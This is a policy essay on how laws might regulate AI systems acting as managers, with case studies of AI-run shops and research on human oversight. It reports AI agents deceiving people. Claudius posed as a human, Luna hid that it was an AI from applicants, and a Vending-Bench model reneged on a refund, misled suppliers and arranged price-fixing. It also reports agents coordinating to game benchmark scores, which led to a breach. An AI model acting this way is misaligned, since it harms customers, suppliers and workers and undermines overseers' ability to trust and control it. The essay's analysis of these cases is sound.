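Supporters of decision-based rules focus on the effect on the worker. A cashier who is dismissed loses her job whether the message came from an "AI regional manager" or from a scheduling tool with no title. A rule about dismissals covers both cases, and an employer can't avoid it by renaming the software. Rules about decisions also cover far more people than rules about titles, since a quarter of EU workers have their shifts set automatically and hardly anyone has an AI director.

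Such a rule also makes a specific person responsible for each decision it covers, which addresses a concern managers have. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who used these tools said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, more than reported any other problem.

Enforcement can also start with workers' complaints, because people notice when they lose their jobs. When a board gives software a seat, no one in a similar position has a reason to complain. The Minecraft experiment suggests that workers may accept poor treatment from software more readily, but it involved a pay cut in a game, and dismissal is harder to overlook. Still, checking what a reviewer did takes much more work than reading a list of directors.

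Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both California bills, says that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". Regulating decisions lets employers keep using AI, while a ban on AI managers might prevent that if courts read "manager" broadly. This probably explains why a version of McNerney's approach has become law in California while the Ohio and Missouri bills have stalled or died.

### What the approach misses

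SB 947 covers dismissal, the most serious decision about a worker, much better than the decisions software makes most often during the job. The bakery's software can't dismiss the cashier on its own, but it could cut her hours from 35 a week to six, and she would probably leave. No reviewer would have to corroborate the cut unless it counted as discipline. Yet Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani found the strongest links with poor conditions where software directs tasks and pace, and tools that sanction workers are among the less common ones.

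A business decision can lead to dismissals without being a decision about any particular worker. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig platforms, notes that the platforms use their data both to manage workers and to make strategic choices, such as where to place stores. If the bakery's AI system recommends closing a branch, forty people may lose their jobs. Even if SB 947 applied, a reviewer could corroborate every dismissal by confirming that the branch was closing, without having to consider whether it should close.

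These rules apply even less to the property company's adviser, which recommends what to buy, what rent to charge and when to borrow. None of that is discipline or dismissal, so the adviser could control the company's whole strategy without triggering SB 947 or the Platform Work Directive.

A legislature could extend the list of protected decisions, as Missouri's committee text did with major transactions and financial reporting. This could work for acquisitions, which are rare and documented. It would not work for pricing, because software may change thousands of prices a day, too many for people to examine individually. Someone would have to approve the pricing system instead, so the law would be regulating what the software can do on its own.

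## The case for restricting AI by capability, and how the rules compare

Under a capability-based restriction, somebody tests what an AI system can do and how independently it can act, and the results determine how a company may use it.

An AI system's capability is separate from its autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a choice that developers make. Developers can build a very capable agent (software that takes actions towards a goal) that consults its user before every step. They can also let a weak one run unattended, such as an agent that can use only a calculator but does sums in the background all day. A legal threshold therefore has to specify whether it measures capability or autonomy.

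### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades them by how much of the program the AI model controls.

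| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Mitchell and colleagues: what the model controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Nothing beyond its own output |
| Second | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | Which preset path the program takes |
| Third | Consultant, who gives advice while the agent leads | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
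| Fourth | Approver, who clears obstacles and signs off on risky actions | Which steps to take, and when to stop |
| Highest | Observer, who can only watch or switch the agent off | Everything, including writing and running new code |

Lawmakers would have to choose a scale carefully. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which a "consultant" is an AI that helps when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is the consultant and the agent runs the job. A statute about "consultant-level" AI could therefore mean nearly opposite things depending on the scale.

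The bakery chain's AI system, which sends its contracts to a managing director for signature, would be at the fourth level of Feng and colleagues' scale. The property company's adviser would be near the bottom of both scales because it only makes recommendations, yet those recommendations have set the company's strategy for three years. The scales measure what software does without a person, not how far people rely on it. Feng and colleagues see part of this problem, since they worry about users who approve everything without thinking and point out that an agent needing one simple approval may be about as risky as one needing none.

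One proposal would have an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the certifier would run its own private tests. A certificate would cover one set of tools and one setting, so the developer would have to renew it after changing either.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

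Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that developers should stop before the highest level of autonomy. They reviewed agent products and research, then sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful, but it also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest on security. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers decide what code an agent can run, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create a breach that no developer foresaw, and it may be able to override human control. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset these risks. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming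 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

They also consider the objection that their position rules out artificial general intelligence, which some people expect to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that humans should keep some control over such a system too.

The false alarm is good evidence for a human check when a mistake would be irreversible, but much weaker evidence for one on a staff roster. The proposed line is also less clear than it looks. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, cites Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that does software engineering, as a sign that programmers are ceding authority. Mitchell and colleagues object only to agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so whether they would object to such an agent depends on how it is restricted.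 An AI system can also run a business without writing any code if it can send emails, place orders and schedule shifts, so a ban on full autonomy would not cover most AI managers.

### What existing thresholds measure

Regulators have treated the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough proxy for its capability. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. Both set requirements for developers but include little about who may use the model.

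California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Kolt notes that both laws also mention conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An AI manager that merely runs a company badly would not come close to posing these risks.

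The laws partly follow developers' own safety frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a foundation for the laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 such frameworks. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and some frameworks add manipulation or AI that copies itself. None of the 12 lists fitness to manage people or money. When OpenAI updated its framework, it put long-range autonomy among the subjects it was still researching rather than those with thresholds. OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance (2026) covers loss of control, along with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

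Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the nearest thing to a threshold for authority. The provision covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge, so it considers a system's place in an organization as well as its skill. But it applies only where sabotage could substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe, and Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies.

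A legislature that wanted to test whether AI systems are fit for authority would find few existing tests to draw on. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, in *Harder Than the Task*. Only 118 (23%) were presented as including any of six features of working in an organization, such as knowledge spread among colleagues or conflicting interests. Just 27 (5%) included authority, meaning who may decide, approve or overrule. All 27 dealt with formal authority, often as a written policy for the agent to follow, and none dealt with the practical control that comes from knowing more than one's superior.

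These features can make an easy task hard. Barres and colleagues give the example of working out employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts may be scattered among a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former staff, and some may be confidential. Conduct is a separate question from capability, since an agent may know whose approval it needs and still act without it.

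Barres and colleagues used an AI model to code each benchmark from its paper, so they probably missed some features that the papers don't describe. The gap is also narrowing. Of the benchmarks published in 2026, 33% included at least one of the six features, compared with 1 of the 49 published before 2023.

### The case for capability thresholds

A capability threshold can apply before anyone gets hurt, because a regulator can require tests before a company puts a system in charge of anything. A worker, by contrast, can contest a dismissal only after it happens. Testing also puts the work on developers, who are few and know their systems better than a small employer could, and one set of tests can serve thousands of customers. A threshold can also exempt simple software, which Ohio's House Bill 469 covers under its broad definition of AI.

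Thresholds can also make companies act. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet and expanded its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating.

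The threshold was only one reason OpenAI slowed down. Barres and colleagues report that in July about 1,200 AI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scores, which led to a breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI cites both the breach and the Astra evidence, so it is hard to tell what the threshold would have achieved alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

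### The difficulties

Capability tests often give no clear answer. Anthropic found its preset thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because models came close to a threshold and nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed it. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide this. It issued five versions of that policy between February and July 2026, faster than any legislature could revise a law.

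Developers also disagree about what to measure. Anterola and colleagues compared thresholds for cyberattacks and found that Google DeepMind's depends on the extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross one threshold but not the other. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks as a category without ever setting a threshold for them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that many developers compare a new model with earlier AI. Each model may then look only slightly riskier than the last, even as the total risk becomes intolerable.

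A system's capabilities also depend on its tools and permissions. OpenAI's finding about Astra holds only "with the right tools and access". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the EU's AI Act because giving an agent new powers can make it riskier without triggering heavier legal duties. It also warns that laws limited to large developers may miss capable agents from small firms. Certificates that lapse when the tools change would help, but a company that connected a new tool every month would need a new certificate each time, and the certifier would have to learn of each change.

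A very capable system can be harmless in a minor role. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a narrow scope for simple jobs and gives the example of Buddy, an agent that answers customers' questions for the hardware chain Bunnings. Such limits make an agent less useful but less able to do harm. A rule based only on capability would treat an agent like Buddy the same as one with access to the payroll if both ran on the same model.

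This suggests regulating permissions as well as ability. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that having a tool isn't permission to use it, and that telling an agent its role doesn't reliably keep it within that role. Controls belong at the point where an action takes effect, such as the payment system. Blycha and colleagues add that technical limits determine what an agent can access but not on whose authority it acts. They think a responsible director couldn't approve such an agent without a way to limit and withdraw its authority.

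### One warehouse under four rules

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A wholesaler's warehouse has 40 workers and an AI system that sets their shifts, buys stock and recommends disciplinary action. A vendor built the system on a leading general-purpose model. The human managing director signs every order and every warning letter.

One week in March, the system misreads a seasonal trend and places 50 orders for garden furniture at $4,000 each. To make up for the $200,000, it cuts five workers' hours from 38 a week to 20. The furniture blocks two aisles, so everyone picks goods more slowly. The system then recommends written warnings for the six slowest workers, and the director signs these along with the orders and the cuts in hours.

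#### A title ban

A ban like Ohio's would forbid the wholesaler from appointing the system as a manager or to any similar role. Anyone challenging the arrangement would have to prove such an appointment, and there is none. If the wholesaler had called the system its "operations manager", it could comply by changing the title to "operations assistant".

A worker might argue that the system fills a manager's role whatever it is called, and the ban would cover the warehouse if the courts agreed.

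On the narrow reading, the ban prevents none of the harm in March. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points out that AI systems can in effect be decision-makers "even when humans formally retain final authority". The ban does guarantee that a human could have refused to sign, and that the owners can question that person afterwards.

#### A decision rule

A rule like California's SB 947 would bar the wholesaler from issuing the six warnings based solely on the system's output. The wholesaler would have to prove that a human had corroborated them, or that it had relied mainly on something else.

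The scanner records are accurate, so a reviewer who checks only those will confirm all six. The reviewer would have to walk across the warehouse to see the furniture. A company that wants to avoid the rule can have its reviewer check only the records, or cut a worker's hours instead of issuing a warning. The rule doesn't cover the furniture orders, and it covers the cut in hours only if that counts as discipline.

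#### A capability threshold

Existing thresholds would not forbid anything in this case. The developer of the underlying model may have duties concerning catastrophic risk, but those duties would not cover $200,000 of garden furniture.

Suppose instead that a legislature banned systems at or above the fourth level of Feng and colleagues' scale from managing staff or money. The warehouse system would be illegal, because it works alone until it needs a signature. To sell a replacement, the vendor would have to prove that the new system consults its user throughout. The wholesaler would have to show that it hadn't changed the approved set-up.

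The vendor could evade the ban by having the system ask the director for his preferences every morning on a form he always leaves blank. The wholesaler could switch to a simple roster program that falls below the threshold and is no better at detecting a blocked aisle. Even a system that consults its user properly might wrongly forecast demand for garden furniture. The ban would also exclude a fully independent system even if it made fewer mistakes than the director.

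#### A combined rule

A combined rule could require a named human to hold the office and answer for the system. For any decision to discipline a worker or cut their hours by more than a quarter, a reviewer would have to consult evidence from outside the system. If the capability test showed that an agent could work unattended, the rule would limit the agent rather than ban it. The payment system would cap its spending, say at $60,000 a week for each type of product, and its vendor would have to retest it when the company added a tool.

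The company would have to keep records proving what its reviewers consulted, and the vendor would have to prove that the limit works. In March, the system would have stopped after 15 orders, leaving the wholesaler with $60,000 of unwanted furniture instead of $200,000. It would have sent the 47% cuts in hours and the warnings to a reviewer.

This rule has gaps too. The system could spread its purchases over several weeks, or the company could cut workers' hours by 24%. The director could write "spoke to the supervisor" on a form without having done so. Ordinary shift changes would still get no review, and a small firm would have to follow three sets of requirements.

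### Which rules would last

The rules would age differently as AI improves. The wording of a title ban won't go out of date, but the ban will matter less as AI systems do more of the work that humans sign off on. A decision rule should last longer because dismissal will mean the same thing in ten years, but reviewers may find it harder to disagree with a system that is usually right. A fixed capability threshold will cover more ordinary software over time unless somebody keeps raising it.

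A spending limit works however capable the system is, as long as the system can't get around it. The Hugging Face breach makes it less safe to assume that it can't. Even so, reviewing important decisions and limiting permissions together would have prevented the most harm in this warehouse, and the title ban would have added little.

| | Title ban | Decision rule | Capability threshold | Combined rule |
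|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High for directors, low for "similar roles" | Moderate, since "primarily" is vague | Low, since test results are often ambiguous | Moderate, with clear limits but more rules |
| Coverage of the warehouse | None | Warnings only | None under present laws, the whole system under a purpose-built one | Warnings, large cuts in hours and large purchases |
| Cost | Very low | Reviewers' time | Testing, mostly by developers and vendors | Highest for a small employer |
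| Easiest evasion | Change the title | Check only the system's own data | Add consultation that nobody uses | Stay just below each limit |
| Durability as AI improves | The wording lasts but the effect shrinks | Good if reviewers can still judge | Poor without frequent updates | Fairly good if the limits hold |

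## How AI systems have performed when put in charge

The strictness of the rules for a warehouse like that one should depend partly on how often an AI manager makes such mistakes. Most of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a small San Francisco startup that tests AI systems by giving them real businesses to run. SKAI and Diella have held their titles for longer, but too little is public about their decisions to judge how well they have performed.

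### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early trial in which an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge and some baskets. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

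Claudius, the AI that Anthropic put in charge of a small office shop, found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful items. But it passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. Staff repeatedly talked it into discounts. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the employee discount, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For part of a night and the next morning, it also claimed to be a human who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. The shop lost money. Anthropic still thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and models could fix many of these faults.

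The second phase partly supported this. Anthropic used a stronger model, gave it a customer database and inventory tools, and opened shops in New York and London. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that revenue rose and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but that Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. According to the company's December 2025 account, discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. This is perhaps to be expected, since Seymour was also a Claude model and had the same tendency to please.

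By August 2025 there were seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that another, at the *Wall Street Journal*, went bankrupt after reporters manipulated its AI agent into giving away its entire stock. Few shops have customers who try to manipulate them for fun, but people would have much stronger reasons to manipulate an AI system that bought supplies for a large company.

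### Andon Market

Running a shop with a lease and employees is a harder test. Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It opened as Andon Market in April 2026. They gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and works by email and phone.

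Luna controls the shop's daily business in practice, but legal power stays with Andon Labs, the company behind it. The shop's website calls Luna the "Owner", and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as effectively the chief executive, though legally it is neither. Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff, with guaranteed pay, and Fortune (2026) quotes its promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Luna refers questions to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

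Reports differ on which model Luna ran on in August. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have switched models at some point, and it has switched since, as a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from 2 December, shows "Claude Fable 5.2" on the shop's screen. That is Anthropic's strongest public model, so the record up to August comes from weaker models than the one running the shop today.

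#### Hiring and pay

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Some computer science students applied out of curiosity, and Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience, which seems reasonable.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said it left this out of the job listing because disclosing it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". But applicants who would be deterred would presumably want to know before accepting. A duty to disclose would solve this regardless of Luna's title.

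*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) links to an April report that Luna was paying its female employees less. With so few employees, the difference could come from one or two individual negotiations, but an employer would still have to be able to explain it.

#### Orders and rotas

The day after the shop opened, Luna, the AI system in charge, lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spare ones up for sale. It chose a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. It couldn't reproduce its own logo, so the moon face on the merchandise differs slightly from the one on the wall.

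A more serious error was a schedule that had one employee working seven days a week, which may have broken California labour law. As the employer, Andon Labs would have faced any penalty. The account comes from the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarizes an article in the technology publication The Decoder but misdates the shop's opening to 2025.

Andon Labs has seen similar mistakes at a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café's first weeks more favorably.

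These mistakes cost little, partly because someone on site could see the eggs. When an AI system buys too much insurance or too many software licences for an office, the surplus isn't visible, and people could take much longer to notice it.

The staff could do less to help when Luna itself was the problem. The store had a human "store lead" in April (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). But when John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty couldn't take any payment because nobody had authorized it. A human manager who expects to be away normally authorizes someone else to take payments. Torous and Noorily exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs they had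 ordered arrived broken.

#### Sales and losses

The shop has made sales but no profit. By August its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, and Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management and poor business sense. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, also attributes the loss to Luna's bad decisions, as well as its limited memory.

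The $100,000 also had to pay for designing, opening and stocking the shop, according to The Star, so part of the drop is probably start-up cost that any manager would have had. New boutiques often lose money in their first months, and a human with the same premises might have lost as much or more. Andon Labs says it never expected a profit.

The shop's business doesn't seem to have improved in the autumn. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), about a visit reported in September, refers to a lack of customers and fast losses. KQED's photograph shows an unexplained figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's screen. If that is the remaining balance, the shop has used up almost three-quarters of its money in eight months.

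### The August dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had done so. The claim needs some qualification, because software had long been closing gig workers' accounts and locking people out of their offices. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes the dismissal more narrowly, as the first known case of a large language model making such a decision. The order of events shows that even this description overstates what Luna did alone.

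Before the employee started, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Its attendance policy required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness after that. The employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, a written warning was due after about four shifts.

Luna didn't follow the policy because the handbook was no longer in its working memory. Over the following months it gave warnings and arranged extra training, but according to TechFeed it formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna also approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card, then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" to keep the employee from leaving the shop unattended.

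Eventually somebody at Andon Labs stepped in and asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its rules and to consider whether this employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and recommended only a warning. A staff member then told it that the employee had already received formal warnings. Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.

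People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and accepted it. California's SB 947 will require roughly this kind of review from employers. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought it would be best to break the news in a conversation, so a person delivered it.

People therefore decided when to raise the question, supplied the fact that changed Luna's answer, and carried out the decision. Asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" also hints at the answer. So the case is weak evidence that an AI manager will dismiss people on its own initiative, but much better evidence that one may write a sensible rule and then fail to apply it. Petersson said a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier".

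This leniency suited the employee but inconvenienced anyone who found the shop closed. It could also become unfair to other staff. If Luna had remembered the handbook a month later and dismissed a second worker for three late arrivals, that worker could have pointed to a colleague who had got away with seventeen.

A co-worker told Pirate Wires that working for Luna was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity" as a boss. He wasn't troubled by the dismissal and worried more that the shop wasn't making money. But Ynet reports that employees found working for Luna "nauseating" and "disgusting". Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, so neither account is strong evidence of how workers in general would feel.

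#### Would other models have done the same?

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. More capable models recommended it more consistently. In an additional test, the much older GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

Three runs per model are too few to distinguish a model that would always recommend dismissal from one that would do so 80% of the time, which has about an even chance of recommending it three times in a row. The replays also seem to measure what a model decides when somebody asks it, whereas Luna's main failure was that it never raised the question.

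### Choosing a replacement

Luna's search for a successor got less attention than the dismissal but is more worrying. Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the first scheduled interview, had changed jobs often and may have been underqualified. In the replays, all seven models recommended hiring the same person in all 21 runs, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Some treated the frequent job changes as broad experience.

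Andon Labs then reminded the models of how the last employee had behaved. In 18 of the 21 replays, the model proposed checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the candidate's references. It arranged a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring the candidate, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally required at least one successful reference check. None succeeded, and the candidate didn't get the job.

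A human check worked here because it was specific. Telling the models about past trouble changed what they planned to do but mostly didn't change the decision, whereas a rule that nobody starts work without a reference did. A company could build such a rule into its hiring software so that no agent can skip it. Seven different models made the same mistake, which also bears on the worry about many firms using the same model.

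### Comparing AI managers with human ones

Andon Market can't show whether Luna does worse than a person would, because no human manager was given $100,000 and an identical shop nearby for comparison. It is also a single, famous shop, whose website advertises its appearance on the front page of the *New York Times*. Barmann suspects that it exists mainly as marketing for Andon Labs. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, the founders say they have no plans for a chain of shops and want to find out how much autonomy an AI system can responsibly hold. Both accounts may be true. Some visitors come to see the AI rather than to shop, and the staff know that journalists may ask about their boss, so neither the sales nor the working relationships are typical.

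Simulations make it easier to compare AI systems with humans. In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, an AI model runs a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. The best model finished with about $2,200 on average and a human player with $844. But only one human played, and only once. Every model also had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or lost track of its orders and never recovered.

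*Mini Amusement Parks* (2025), from the AI company Skyfall, reported nearly the opposite result. People and AI agents managed the same simulated theme park, where the benefits of a decision may appear only much later. The people outperformed the agents by a factor of 6.5 in the easy version and 9.8 in the medium one. Models have improved so much since then that we can't tell from either result who would win today.

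Later results from Vending-Bench raise a different problem, which is misconduct. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than earlier models, finishing a simulated year with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, misled suppliers about its other offers and, in a version with competitors, organized a price-fixing arrangement. It may have realized that it was in a simulation, and the instruction practically encouraged such conduct. But company owners give their managers similar instructions, though usually less bluntly.

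The faults of AI managers may change as the models improve. Claudius and Luna were too accommodating, but Petersson now worries about the opposite fault, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. In a trial that measured only profit, a shop that made money by cheating its suppliers would look like a success, so a useful trial also has to record how the agent treats people.

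Skyfall also plans to buy an existing company and let an AI system run it. The company's accounts from its years under human management would provide some of the basis for comparison that Andon Market lacks. The comparison would be imperfect, because new owners often change a company whoever manages it, and economic conditions change too. A better test would randomly assign AI managers to ten of twenty similar shops owned by one chain and compare profits, staff turnover and complaints after a year, though the AI models would probably be out of date by the time the results came in.

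### Who is responsible in a team of agents

A larger company would probably use many agents rather than one Luna, which creates its own problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in human groups. Agents in a team checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

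Naming a safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticize one another's work didn't reliably help. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive in Project Vend, had a more senior title but helped less, possibly because its job was much broader.

This is some evidence that formal roles matter even among AI agents, which complicates the argument that only practical control counts. It gives companies a reason to assign an agent a definite responsibility, which a broadly worded ban on "similar roles" might discourage. But a safety lead of this kind doesn't need a board seat or the power to sign contracts. A company could give an agent the job and still hold a human officer responsible for the whole team, provided the officer finds out when the safety lead objects.

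## Whether a human office-holder keeps control

A human officer who answers for an AI system can overrule its mistakes only if they notice them. Ohio's title ban and California's review rule both rest on the assumption that officers usually will. The bakery chain's managing director has little time to spot mistakes, because she gets sixty contracts a day from the AI system. Even if she spent eight hours on nothing else, she would have eight minutes for each.

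### Why people approve bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias follow wrong advice and miss problems that the system hasn't flagged. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. An approval form can easily add that extra effort by requiring one click to approve but a written explanation to refuse.

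People who lack time approve things carelessly even without AI. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied the main trial court in Los Angeles, where companies that buy unpaid debts seek judgments against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Replacing an AI manager with an overworked human would not necessarily restore careful decisions.

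A reviewer with plenty of time may still see only what the system reports. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this worsened the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. A board that knows its company mainly through an AI system's summaries could make a similar mistake.

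A summary can also change what people think is important. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw a defendant's predicted risk score gave risk more weight relative to other factors, often without realizing it. If the property company's AI adviser opens every report with the expected rent, the directors may gradually stop asking about the tenants.

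### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which more than 1,300 people tried seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, as summarized by Wharton Executive Education (2026). Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the tempting answer about half the time. In the first experiment, people who consulted it rejected only 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, and they were more confident than the people without one.

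In another experiment, some participants earned a little money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about twice as many as the other participants did, but still accepted more than half. The puzzles were designed to mislead people, so a finance chief reviewing a loan would probably do better.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also found that feedback made people less likely to follow a wrong assistant. Students answered questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the wrong answer. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow such an assistant only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that was always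 right. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded students 48% of the time. Students in an earlier test had done about as well on the questions as they would have by guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

This is a problem for boards, because directors may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was a mistake, and by then the AI system has advised them on many other acquisitions.

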